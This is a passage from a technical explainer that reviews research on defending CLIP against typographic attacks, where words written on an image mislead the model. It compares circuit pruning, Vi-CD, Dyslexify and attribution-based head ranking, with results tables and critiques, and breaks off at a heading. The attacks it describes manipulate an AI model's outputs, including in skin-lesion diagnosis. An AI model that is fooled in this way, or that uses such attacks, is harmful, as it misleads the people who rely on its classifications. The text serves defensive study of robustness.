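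They then ran CLA on 25 images of each concept paired with itself, such as two tabby cats, and edge-pruned the resulting circuit. If the circuit carries the concept "tabby", accuracy should fall on the pairs that include a tabby and stay the same on the others.

For comparison, they pruned the same number of neurons chosen in three other ways. Pruning random neurons or those with the largest weights made almost no difference. Pruning the most active neurons lowered accuracy on the affected pairs, but pruning the CLA circuit lowered it much further. Many of the most active neurons weren't in the CLA circuit, which fits the example of the neuron that had an activation of 8 but little effect. Accuracy on the unaffected pairs rose slightly, because the network stopped wrongly choosing pairs with the pruned concept.

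After Rajaram and colleagues pruned the sports-car circuit, they gave the network images of a sports car with a loafer. It assigned roughly equal probability to each of the five pairs that include a loafer, so it seems to have still detected the loafer but lost the information it used to choose among those pairs.

This is good evidence that CLA can find neurons for a concept and that pruning them can be selective. But the CatFish pictures never overlap, and no pair depends on one concept overriding another. In a typographic attack, the word often overlaps the object, and the neurons that respond to the word may also respond to the thing it names.

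### The traffic-light test

For CLIP, Rajaram and colleagues chose the task of deciding whether a traffic light is red or green. They collected three types of image:

- photographs of red and green traffic lights, which they found by searching LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, with CLIP;
- ImageNet photographs with the phrase "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" typed on them in a random size, colour and position;
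- photographs of traffic lights with the phrase for the opposite colour typed on them.

They set aside 50 images to find circuits and 100 of each type for testing. The text circuit presumably came from the second type, since those images have only the typed phrase in common. They then applied circuit pruning to the text circuit in layer 2, 3 or 4 of CLIP's image encoder, trying a range of widths $k$.

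The best setting, which pruned 6% of the edges in layer 3, raised the share of attacked images in which CLIP named the right colour from 3% to 87%. CLIP had only two captions to choose from, so the attack success rate fell from 97% to 13%.

Pruning may change the embedding only slightly. Rajaram and colleagues' poster shows one attacked image for which pruning turns a confident wrong answer into a confident right one. The probabilities they give correspond to a shift in the log-odds of about 5.2. If the softmax scale is 100, the gap between the two similarities moved by only 0.05, about as much as in the labelled-apple example.

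The result depended on the layer, which Rajaram and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP combines words and objects in a particular part of the network. That would fit the discovery of multimodal neurons, which respond both to a thing and to its name. Removing neurons after words and objects have been combined would also damage recognition of the object, and removing them too early might miss the word, because early layers may not have neurons that represent whole words.

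### How much the 87% proves

The improvement is too large to be due to chance. With 100 images, a score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. Breaking the network can't explain it either, because a model that guessed between two captions would score 50%. Almost certainly, the pruned network kept some information about the colour of the light, and this determined most of its answers.

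A network could score 100% on the attacked images without using the traffic light, because the right answer is always the opposite of the typed phrase. It would only need to read the phrase and choose the other caption. Pruning probably didn't produce such a network, but accuracy on the plain traffic-light photographs would show whether it did. Rajaram and colleagues had collected those photographs, but they don't report accuracy on them after pruning. They also don't report accuracy on other unattacked images, so they give no measurement for CLIP to support their description of the interventions as "minimally destructive to model performance".

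We can't work out the share of neurons removed from the 6% figure, because Rajaram and colleagues don't explain how they count edges. Suppose the circuit takes the same fraction $f$ of the neurons in each of two adjacent layers. If an edge counts as pruned only when both its ends are in the circuit, the pruned share is $f^2$, so pruning 6% of the edges means removing nearly a quarter of the neurons ($f \approx 0.24$). If an edge counts when either end is in the circuit, the share is $1-(1-f)^2$, and $f$ is only about 3%. Silencing 3% of a layer is a minor edit, but silencing a quarter may not be.

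The CLIP test also lacks the controls that make CatFish convincing. Rajaram and colleagues don't report attacked accuracy after pruning the same number of random neurons, or of the most active ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on CLA's choice of neurons. They don't name the CLIP model either, but the numbered layers, channels and shortcut connections suggest it is one of the ResNets.

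Rajaram and colleagues tried three layers and many widths, and they don't mention using a separate set of images to choose the best combination. If they chose it on the test images, 87% is somewhat too high. In the MILAN experiment, choosing the stopping point on the misleading test images accounted for 1.8 of the 4.9 points gained. A bias of a few points wouldn't matter much next to a rise of 84, but a defender facing a different attack would still have to choose a layer and a width without knowing the correct answers.

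The same two phrases appear in the images that CLA used and in the attacked images. The circuit could therefore be a general text detector, as Rajaram and colleagues call it, or a detector for the written words "red" and "green". Pruning either would defeat this attack, but only pruning a general detector would also keep CLIP from labelling an apple as an iPod when a note on it reads "iPod". The photographs also came from a CLIP search for "red traffic light" and "green traffic light", so CLIP already matches them well to the right caption. That makes the correct answer easier to recover than it would be for an object that CLIP barely recognises.

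Another set of 50 images might have produced a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that CLA and similar methods depend too much on the example images. They instead run the search many times, leaving out a random part of the images each time, and keep only the neurons that turn up consistently. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the resulting circuits were smaller and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Anani and colleagues tested simpler scores than CLA's, and did not test CLIP. Rajaram and colleagues found that their own circuits change little when $k$ changes slightly, but they did not vary the images.

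### A later test with the missing controls

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, ran an experiment that includes several measurements missing from the traffic-light test. They class CLA as a node-based method because it identifies important neurons but not the connections between them. Their own method, Vi-CD, looks for connections between attention heads and MLPs in a vision transformer, here a Base-size OpenCLIP model with 32-by-32-pixel patches.

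Vi-CD uses pairs of images, one with an attack word and one without. One connection at a time, it replaces the value from the attacked image with the value from the unattacked one. If the score for the attacker's class barely changes, the connection isn't part of the attack circuit. Żukowska and colleagues did this for 13 words that worked well as attacks.

They didn't zero the circuit. For each component $j$ in it, they computed a direction $v_j$, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without the word. At run time they subtract the part of the output $h$ that points in that direction:

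$$h' = h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v_j, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}.$$

They do this separately at each patch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, this removes only the part of the component's output associated with the attack, whereas zero ablation would remove the whole output.

The table gives their averages on ImageNet for three styles of added text, before and after the intervention, in percent.

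| Added text | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 39.1 → 2.8 |
| Small | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 39.4 → 1.6 |
| Bezel-style | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 39.5 → 3.1 |

Removing the circuit lowers clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points for large and small text, but by about seven points for bezel-style text. Removing random circuits of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, so the benefit depends on which connections Vi-CD finds.

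The table also shows how much the two-caption format inflates the traffic-light result. With large text, the attack success rate fell by 36 points, but accuracy on attacked images rose by only 15 because the model assigned the other images to another wrong class. The traffic-light test has no other wrong class, so every image that the model stops classifying by its text counts as correct.

Even interventions in early layers lowered the attack success rate. This is compatible with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the written word reaches the class token late, because Żukowska and colleagues alter the patch tokens as well as the class token, and the word is present in the patch tokens from the start.

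When they used different samples of images to find circuits for ordinary object classes, the circuits for the same class shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They interpret this as redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. If text reading is redundant in the same way, removing one circuit might leave another that still works. Their attack results don't rule this out for other words, because the results are averages over attacks with the 13 words they had used to find the circuits.

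## Removing the attention heads that read text

The traffic-light experiment searched for text-reading neurons in a network that was probably a ResNet. In a vision transformer, the attention heads are the obvious place to look, because only they can move information about a word from the image patches to the class token.

Gandelsman and colleagues had already described many of CLIP's heads by the kind of information they add to the embedding. They used an algorithm called TextSpan to label all 64 heads in the last four layers of the Large model, including the letter head mentioned earlier. For each head, TextSpan takes the head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and computes their dot products with the embeddings of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose dot product varies most between images, subtracts that sentence's direction from the contributions,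 and repeats the search. For some heads, the chosen sentences share an obvious theme, such as colours, textures, places or the number of objects.

Many other heads have no clear theme, and removing a head that has one may not have the expected effect. In the Large model, removing the heads whose descriptions concerned location produced the 25-point gain on Waterbirds. But Gandelsman and colleagues also tried removing ten random heads, and the best of five attempts raised accuracy by ten points. In the Huge model, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy by only six points.

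*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) replaced reading descriptions with an automatic search for heads that carry information about written words. Hufe and colleagues later improved the search, named it Dyslexify and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Where the word reaches the class token

The search builds on the linear probes described earlier, which could decode the object gradually better from layer to layer but the written word only after an abrupt rise in the second half of the network. Each probe is a simple formula,

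$$\hat{y}_\ell = W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the class token's state at layer $\ell$, and training sets $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The probe predicts the class with the largest entry in $\hat{y}_\ell$, so its accuracy measures how easily a linear formula can read the answer off the class token at that depth.

The patches contain the word from the start, so low accuracy in an early layer means that no head has yet copied it to the class token in a form that a linear probe can use. An abrupt rise in accuracy therefore suggests that a few heads in particular layers do most of the copying.

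Attention blocks raised the probes' accuracy and MLPs tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among the attention heads. They also measured how varied the class token's states are across images by counting the principal components needed to account for 95% of their variance. In the Base model, attention usually raised this number and MLPs usually lowered it, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. The last few layers were less regular, with the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raising the number and the attention block in layer 11 lowering it sharply.

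They suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. A linear probe can't tell discarded information from information that an MLP has rewritten in a more complicated form, though. The result is a good reason to start with the heads, but it doesn't show that MLPs play no part in reading. (The attack circuits that Żukowska and colleagues traced can include both.)

### Scoring heads by where they look

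A head that reads text should look at text. To measure this, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from Unsplash, a website of free pictures, and added writing at the bottom centre of each. Because the writing is always in the same place, the same set of patches $M$ covers it in every image. The Typographic Attention Score is essentially the share of a head's attention to the patches that falls on $M$, averaged over the images in the dataset $D$:

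$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{\sum_{j \in M} A_{0j}(x)}{\sum_{j \geq 1} A_{0j}(x)}.$$

Here $A_{0j}(x)$ is again the class token's attention to position $j$. The denominator leaves out position 0, the class token itself, so the score measures what share of a head's attention to the image patches falls on text, not how much attention the patches get in total. If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the class token, 0.6 on the patches with text and 0.2 on the other patches, its score on that image is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. A head that puts 0.96 on the class token, 0.03 on the patches with text and 0.01 on the others also scores 0.75, although only 0.04 of its attention goes to the image.

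A head that spread its attention evenly over the patches would score 21.4%, which implies $M$ covers 42 of the 196 patches in the Base model. The average score in that model was 26.9%, so most heads put little extra attention on the text. A few scored roughly 80%, about three times the average, and all of them are in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy starts to climb steeply only after the layers that contain these heads. Hufe and colleagues found a similar correspondence in the four larger models.

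Forty-two patches is a large area for one line of text, and a head that attends mostly to the bottom of any picture would also score well. Hufe and colleagues tested the top-scoring head in the Base model, head 5 in layer 6, on other images. It paid more attention to the patches when ImageNet-100 pictures had an added word, even though those words appear at random positions. Given a random picture with an added word and a random original, the head attends more to the patches of the picture with the word 88.7% of the time.

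The original pictures fell into two groups, one in which the head paid little attention to the patches and one in which it paid a lot. Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in the second group, so some of the exceptions weren't really mistakes. This head responds to writing in general, not just to the bottom of a picture or to one style of overlay.

However, they made this check for only one head, and a head's output depends on the value vector it copies from each position as well as on its attention. Liu and colleagues object that attention weights don't reveal what a head encodes. For example, a head could attend to a sticky note but copy its colour rather than its text. The score is best treated as a ranking of candidate heads, which still have to be tested.

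### Choosing which heads to remove

Dyslexify tests the heads in order of their scores, starting with the highest. At each step it runs the model with the current circuit removed, on clean images and on images with an added word. Removal here affects only what the heads add to the class token. The search works as follows:

1. Add the next head to the circuit provisionally.
2. If clean accuracy is now a full percentage point or more below that of the original model, take the head out again and stop.
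3. If attacked accuracy hasn't improved, take the head out and go on to the next one. The search allows at most ten such skips in a row.
4. Otherwise, keep the head and go on.

A short run with invented figures shows each outcome:

| Head tried | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 52.0 | Starting point |
| First | 79.9 | 56.0 | Add |
| Second | 79.8 | 55.8 | Skip |
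| Third | 78.9 | 60.0 | Stop |

Also removing the second head barely lowers clean accuracy, but the model does slightly worse on attacked images than with only the first head removed. Removing the third head would raise attacked accuracy by four points but bring clean accuracy 1.1 points below the original 80.0%, so the search rejects it and ends. The finished circuit contains only the first head, and the defended model scores 79.9% on clean images and 56.0% on attacked ones.

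The one-point tolerance applies to the whole circuit, so a head that doesn't help against attacks can still use up part of it. The first version of Dyslexify didn't skip such heads, and kept adding heads until clean accuracy fell too far. In the largest model, ViT-bigG, it removed 59 heads and raised attacked accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 15.5 points. The revised search removed only 26 heads and gained 16.7 points. In the Large model, the circuit grew from 13 heads to 29, and the gain rose from 13.1 to 20.3 points. The undefended models' scores differ slightly between the two versions, but by much less than the Large model's improvement.

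The revised search can still miss useful heads. Suppose two heads each copy enough of a word to fool CLIP. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still copies the word. Dyslexify would remove each in turn, find no improvement and restore it, even though removing both would stop the attack. Żukowska and colleagues found evidence that CLIP has several overlapping circuits for the same object, so it could realistically have them for words too. The search also stops at the first head that breaks the tolerance, so it never tests the heads further down the list, some of which might do little harm if removed.

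The procedure needs images with known classes to measure both accuracies, but it doesn't change any weights or compute any gradients. With the full ImageNet-100 training set and one Nvidia H200 processor, it took about an hour for the Base model and six and a half hours for the Large. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random sample of images gives nearly the same circuits. After the search, the defence adds no computation when the model classifies an image.

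### Turning the heads' attention up and down

Removing a set of heads and seeing fewer successful attacks is already causal evidence. To test the explanation more closely, Hufe and colleagues left the circuit's heads running and changed how much they attended to the picture. In this method, called attention reweighting, $\alpha$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to itself.

For example, a head might normally give half its attention to the class token, 0.4 to the patches with the word and 0.1 to the other patches. These invented figures change with $\alpha$ as follows:

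| $\alpha$ | Class token | Patches with the word | Other patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The word's patches get four times as much attention as the others at every value of $\alpha$ below 1. Reweighting therefore reduces everything the head takes from the patches, both the word and the rest of the picture, so the method relies on having chosen heads that take in mostly text.

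Hufe and colleagues applied each value of $\alpha$ to all the heads in the circuit at once and ran the model on ImageNet-100 pictures with a wrong label typed on them. As $\alpha$ rose, CLIP gave less probability to the written label and more to the true object. As $\alpha$ fell, the attacks became more effective. (A figure caption in the first version describes $\alpha$ the other way round, as the attention that goes to the patches. The equation and the description of the results agree with the direction given here, and Liu and colleagues suppress text by setting $\alpha$ to 1.)

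The increase at low values of $\alpha$ suggests that these heads carry information about the written word to the class token, and that CLIP's answer depends on how much they carry. If removing the circuit worked only by damaging the network in general, there would be no reason to expect the written label to become more probable when the heads attend more to the picture.

Hufe and colleagues also noticed that the circuit's heads direct much of their attention to the class token when a picture contains no text. They compare this to an attention sink, a position where a head can put its attention when it has nothing useful to pass on. That interpretation fits an earlier finding by Gandelsman and colleagues that the class token's direct contribution through attention to itself has a negligible effect on CLIP's accuracy. A head that attends only to the class token is therefore close to being switched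 off in terms of its direct contribution.

The top-scoring head is in layer 6, before the last four layers, which make most of the direct contribution to the embedding. If that head influences the answer, it probably does so mainly through later heads and MLPs that use what it wrote to the class token, so Hufe and colleagues had to run the altered network to measure its effect.

### How much accuracy returns

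Hufe and colleagues applied Dyslexify to five OpenCLIP models. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after removal, on clean ImageNet-100 images and on a version with wrong labels typed on them. The last column shows how much the typed labels lower accuracy.

| Model | Heads removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 27.4 → 8.2 |
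| ViT-L/14 | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 27.9 → 7.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 29.7 → 8.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 36.5 → 13.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 23.2 → 6.1 |

Removing at most a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy under attack by 16.7 to 22.1 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in every model.

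The defence is incomplete. After removal, the Base model classifies 75.0% of clean images correctly but only 66.8% of attacked ones, so the added word still lowers accuracy by about eight points. Across the five models, Dyslexify closes between 62% and 74% of the gap. Some of the rest may come from heads outside the circuit that also carry the word to the class token. The typed label also covers part of the picture, which no change to the heads can restore, but this can't explain most of the remaining gap. When Hufe and colleagues blurred the text, which also hides what is around it, accuracy was higher than with Dyslexify at every model size.

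The circuits came from a search on ImageNet-100 images with added words, so this test uses classes and a style of attack that were already part of the search. Hufe and colleagues also tested the same defended models on attacks typed onto other kinds of pictures and on photographed attacks. The table gives the gain in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Food-101 contains pictures of dishes, and Aircraft requires a model to distinguish 100 aircraft variants.

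| Model | Food-101, typed | Aircraft, typed | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.6 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 14.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 28.7 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 21.8 |

Every figure is positive, which is good evidence that the heads read more than the names of the ImageNet-100 classes. The gains on pictures of food are at least as large as those on ImageNet-100 in all but one model. Liu and colleagues tested Dyslexify on the same five models, using less data, and included their pictures with neon signs, engraved plates and other text edited into the scene. Average accuracy on those pictures rose from 57.7% to 71.4%, so the benefit extends beyond plain overlays and sticky notes.

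The results for Disentangling vary most, from 9.4 to 31.1 points, but the set has only 180 images. After removal, the Large model classified 109 of them (60.6%) correctly. The set probably includes 20 images with no attack word. If the model classified all 20 correctly, its accuracy on the attacked images was only about 56%.

The gains on Aircraft are much smaller, partly because the task is hard even without an attack. The attack lowered the Large model's accuracy from 36.4% to 13.8%, so a perfect defence could have gained only about 23 points. Removing the heads gained 9.5. Removal closed about a fifth of the gap in ViT-g and about two-thirds in ViT-bigG. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that many variants have names made of digits and letters, such as "747-400", and the heads that matter most for these may differ from those that matter most for ordinary words.

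The limit of one point on the loss of clean accuracy applies only to ImageNet-100, because Dyslexify checks clean accuracy only on the images used in the search. The Large model lost 1.2 points on clean pictures of food and 1.7 on clean pictures of aircraft. These are modest losses, but someone who wants to protect a model for a specific task should run the search on images from that task. (The procedure also makes CLIP much worse at reading words when reading is the task, as one would expect.)

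### Skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also ran the search on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of the Large model for classifying skin lesions. If someone adds a misleading label to a photograph of a malignant lesion, the model may classify it as benign. They built the circuit with images from ISIC2019, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, and tested the result on four datasets with and without added labels.

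| Test set | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 → 77.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 22.6 → 6.6 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 → 84.4 | 62.1 → 81.4 | 22.0 → 3.0 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 → 32.5 | 19.7 → 26.5 | 12.3 → 6.0 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 → 40.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 | 16.2 → 15.8 |

The defence works best on the Melanoma set, where the added label lowers accuracy by only three points after removal. On ISIC2019, where the model classifies lesions only as benign or malignant, removal also restores most of the lost accuracy. On BCN20k, which has eight possible diagnoses, removal halves the accuracy gap.

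On HAM10k, by contrast, which has seven diagnoses, removing the heads raised attacked accuracy by 4.9 points but also raised clean accuracy by 4.5, so the added label did almost as much harm as before. The removal seems to have changed how the model classifies these lesions in general without protecting it from the text. The higher clean accuracy is also not evidence of better diagnosis. About two-thirds of the full HAM10k collection is ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would score well above 40% on it.

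ISIC2019 includes photographs from both BCN20k and HAM10k, so those two sets aren't independent tests of a circuit built on ISIC2019. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for this use, because it gives the same weight to a harmless mole classified as malignant as to a melanoma classified as benign. A clinic would need to know how many melanomas the defended model still misses when the picture contains the word "benign".

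## Finding text-reading heads without labelled images

Dyslexify ranks heads by how much they attend to text, but a head can attend to text without passing on the word. It then tests the heads one at a time. Each test requires running the model on labelled images with and without added text, and the larger models have hundreds of heads. Someone who wants to protect CLIP on a new kind of picture may have no labelled images.

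Liu and colleagues proposed two ways to rank heads by their outputs. In their training-free paper, accepted at ECCV 2026, they probe each head's output with random directions. In their label-free paper, they train a small network to break each head's output into parts. In both papers, they then suppress the selected heads by attention reweighting with $\alpha = 1$.

### Tracing a head's output back to the patches

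A head's output at the class token is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is its attention to position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector there. Pick any direction $u$ in the head's output space, and write $V_j = v_j \cdot u$ for the amount of that direction at position $j$. The head passes on the amount

$$F = o \cdot u = \sum_j A_j V_j.$$

To find which patches $F$ comes from, Liu and colleagues calculate how much it would rise if the head attended slightly more to one of them. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of position $j$ before the softmax. Raising $s_j$ increases $A_j$ at the rate $A_j(1-A_j)$ and reduces every other weight $A_k$ at the rate $A_j A_k$. Adding up the effects on $F$ gives

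$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j V_j - A_j\sum_k A_k V_k = A_j\,(V_j - F).$$

A patch therefore gets a positive attribution only if the head attends to it and it has more of the direction than the head's average. In the invented example below, two heads have the same attention pattern but copy different things.

| | Class token | Word | Rest of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention $A_j$, both heads | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
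| $V_j$, first head | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Attribution, first head | −0.64 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| $V_j$, second head | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution, second head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first head has $F = 3.2$, and almost all of it comes from the word. The second has $F = 3$, but it would pass on the same amount wherever it attended. Dyslexify's attention score is 0.75 for both.

To turn attributions into a score for text, Liu and colleagues add random words along the edges of unlabelled photographs, so they know which patches the text covers. They set negative attributions to zero and take the average over the text patches, $T$, and over the other patches, $R$. The normalized Text Attribution Score is

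$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T+R}.$$

Suppose a picture has two text patches with attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, and eight other patches, one with 0.4 and the rest with zero. Then $T = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and the score is 0.8. A head with no preference would score 0.5. This score is higher because the text has the same total attribution as the rest of the picture but covers a quarter as many patches.

### Why random directions might be enough

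The formula needs a direction $u$. Learning meaningful directions usually takes a lot of data and computation, so Liu and colleagues draw them at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. In the Base model, each head has 64 dimensions and therefore 1,024 directions.

Their argument for this starts by splitting each value vector into a part along the concept of interest, $c$, and a remainder: $v_i = a_i c + \xi_i$. A random direction picks up some of both:

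$$v_i \cdot u = a_i\,(c \cdot u) + \xi_i \cdot u.$$

The first term is the signal and the second is interference from everything else the head encodes. A direction is useful if the signal on the weakest patch with the concept exceeds the interference on every patch. With $N$ positions, and leaving out a safety margin that Liu and colleagues add, the probability that one random direction achieves this is roughly

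$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{4\,\lVert\xi_{\max}\rVert^2 \ln N}{2a^2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the concept's strength on that weakest patch and $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest remainder.

The result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because signal and interference shrink at the same rate as that number grows. Using a single head helps because its output contains fewer other concepts than the full residual stream, which makes $\xi_{\max}$ smaller. With $N = 197$ and $a = 1$, about 41 random directions give a 95% chance of at least one useful one if the largest remainder has length 0.5, compared with about 116,000 if its length is 1.

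However, this argument is about finding one good direction, and the score that Liu and colleagues use doesn't pick out the good ones. It averages over all of them. For Gaussian directions like theirs, the average positive attribution of a patch is proportional to

$$A_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert,$$

which is the head's attention to the patch times the distance between that patch's value vector and the head's output. This is an improvement on attention alone, since it gives no credit to a head that copies the same thing from everywhere. But nothing in it is specific to words. A head that copied the colour of a sticky note could also get a high score.

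The search uses 1,280 images and takes 7.5 seconds for the Base model and 46 seconds for ViT-bigG on one Nvidia A100 processor, whereas Dyslexify took about an hour for the Base model on a newer processor. Liu and colleagues examine only the last 20% of the layers and by default select heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In ViT-H, this threshold selects 15 heads and raises accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Lowering it to half a standard deviation selects 24 heads and gives 75.9% accuracy, while raising it to two standard deviations selects four heads and gives 66.5%.

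In the Base model, the last 20% of layers is the last two or three. Dyslexify's top-ranked head is in layer 6, so this search can't select it. Even so, in Liu and colleagues' tests the two methods bring the Base model to nearly the same accuracy on RTA-100, 67.9% for Dyslexify and 68.7% for random directions. The path from a written word to the answer seems to be open to interruption in more than one place.

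### Sparse transcoders and the Clarity Score

The label-free paper replaces random directions with ones learned by a transcoder, a small network that predicts a later part of a model's activations from an earlier part. Here it predicts what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream from the outputs of the heads in that layer. It represents those outputs with a much larger set of numbers called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a breed of cat or the presence of lettering.

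Liu and colleagues use a transcoder that gives each head its own encoder. In an ordinary transcoder, one latent could mix the outputs of several heads, so the researchers couldn't tell which head it belonged to. In the Base model each head has 1,024 latents, which makes 12,288 in a layer. The transcoder keeps only the 128 strongest, and a single decoder combines them. Training needs only unlabelled ImageNet images, and CLIP's weights stay fixed.

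They rank the heads in two ways. One is the normalized Text Attribution Score again, with a latent's encoder vector in place of the random $u$. The other is the Clarity Score, which Dreyer and colleagues had proposed for judging how coherent a learned concept is. For a latent $c$, take the $N$ images that activate it and let $x_i$ be their CLIP embeddings, scaled to length 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images:

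$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j.$$

A latent for Siamese cats responds to pictures that resemble one another, so three of them might have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, for a Clarity Score of 0.75. A latent for lettering might respond to a camera lens, a book cover and a shop sign, with similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25, for a score of 0.25. Real latents can differ this much. In the Base model, two text latents have scores of 0.23 and 0.27, and two object latents have scores of 0.70 and 0.72.

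A head's score is the average over its latents. Liu and colleagues select heads that score more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. For example, if a layer has five heads that score 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.39, the average is 0.56 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The cutoff is therefore about 0.47, and only the last head is selected.

It's a little surprising that this works, because the Clarity Score contains no information about text. A low score means only that a head responds to pictures that look different to CLIP, so a head for some colour or texture might also score low. But heads with low Clarity Scores tend to have high Text Attribution Scores in all 29 late layers of the five models, which suggests that low scores usually indicate reading.

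The Clarity Score also relies on CLIP, the model that text misleads, to measure how similar pictures are. If many pictures contain the same word, CLIP will rate them as similar, and a text latent will look like an object latent. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding words from a set of only five to the images used for scoring. They then compared the resulting ranking of heads with the accuracy regained by suppressing each head alone. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the Base model and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. It didn't fall when they measured similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. DINOv2 is probably also the better choice for a collection in which every image has the same watermark.

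### Results on CLIP

The table gives average accuracy over the same five OpenCLIP models as before, in percent.

| Defence | ImageNet-100, clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

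Both rankings beat Dyslexify by about four or five points on the two larger attacked sets, RTA-100 and ImageNet-100-Text-D. The whole advantage on RTA-100 comes from the three largest models. Dyslexify beats the Clarity Score by 1.8 points in the Base model and 3.1 points in the Large model.

Dyslexify's results also depend on who runs the method. In these tests, Liu and colleagues gave it less data than its inventors did, and ViT-g reached 59.9% on RTA-100. In their training-free paper, the same group reported 67.0% for the same model and method. Hufe and colleagues, using all their data, averaged 68.5% across five models, only one or two points below the newer rankings. On PAINT, they averaged 72.2%, slightly higher than either of the newer rankings.

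On Disentangling, by contrast, the table understates the improvement over Dyslexify. Dyslexify's percentages are consistent with a total of 180 images, including 20 that probably have no attack word, while the percentages for no defence and the two new rankings are consistent with a total of 160. If Dyslexify classified all 20 correctly, its average on the other 160 is about 59%, which is about 23 points below the Clarity Score's.

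We can use the same adjustment to compare learned directions with random ones. Random directions averaged 78.7% on the larger version of Disentangling, or about 76% on the 160 attacked images, compared with 75.8% for the Text Attribution Score with transcoders. On RTA-100, random directions scored 71.7% and learned ones 70.8%. On the pictures with edited-in text, they scored 77.0% and 76.7%. Training the transcoders doesn't seem to improve the Text Attribution Score.

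A direct test in the label-free paper agrees. Liu and colleagues compared several rankings with the measured effect of suppressing each head alone:

| Ranking | Rank correlation, ViT-B/16 | Rank correlation, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text Attribution Score, one encoder per head | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text Attribution Score, one encoder per layer | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Attribution without a transcoder | 0.65 | 0.40 |
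| Clarity Score, one encoder per head | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, one encoder per layer | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The separate encoders matter because computing the Clarity Score requires knowing which head each latent belongs to. Someone willing to add words to images can find text-reading heads without transcoders.

No ranking is very accurate in ViT-H. Its top quarter of heads by Clarity Score includes just under half of the quarter that suppressing individually helps most, compared with 83% in the Base model. Testing heads one at a time is also an imperfect standard because it misses heads that duplicate one another.

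### Are the selected heads special?

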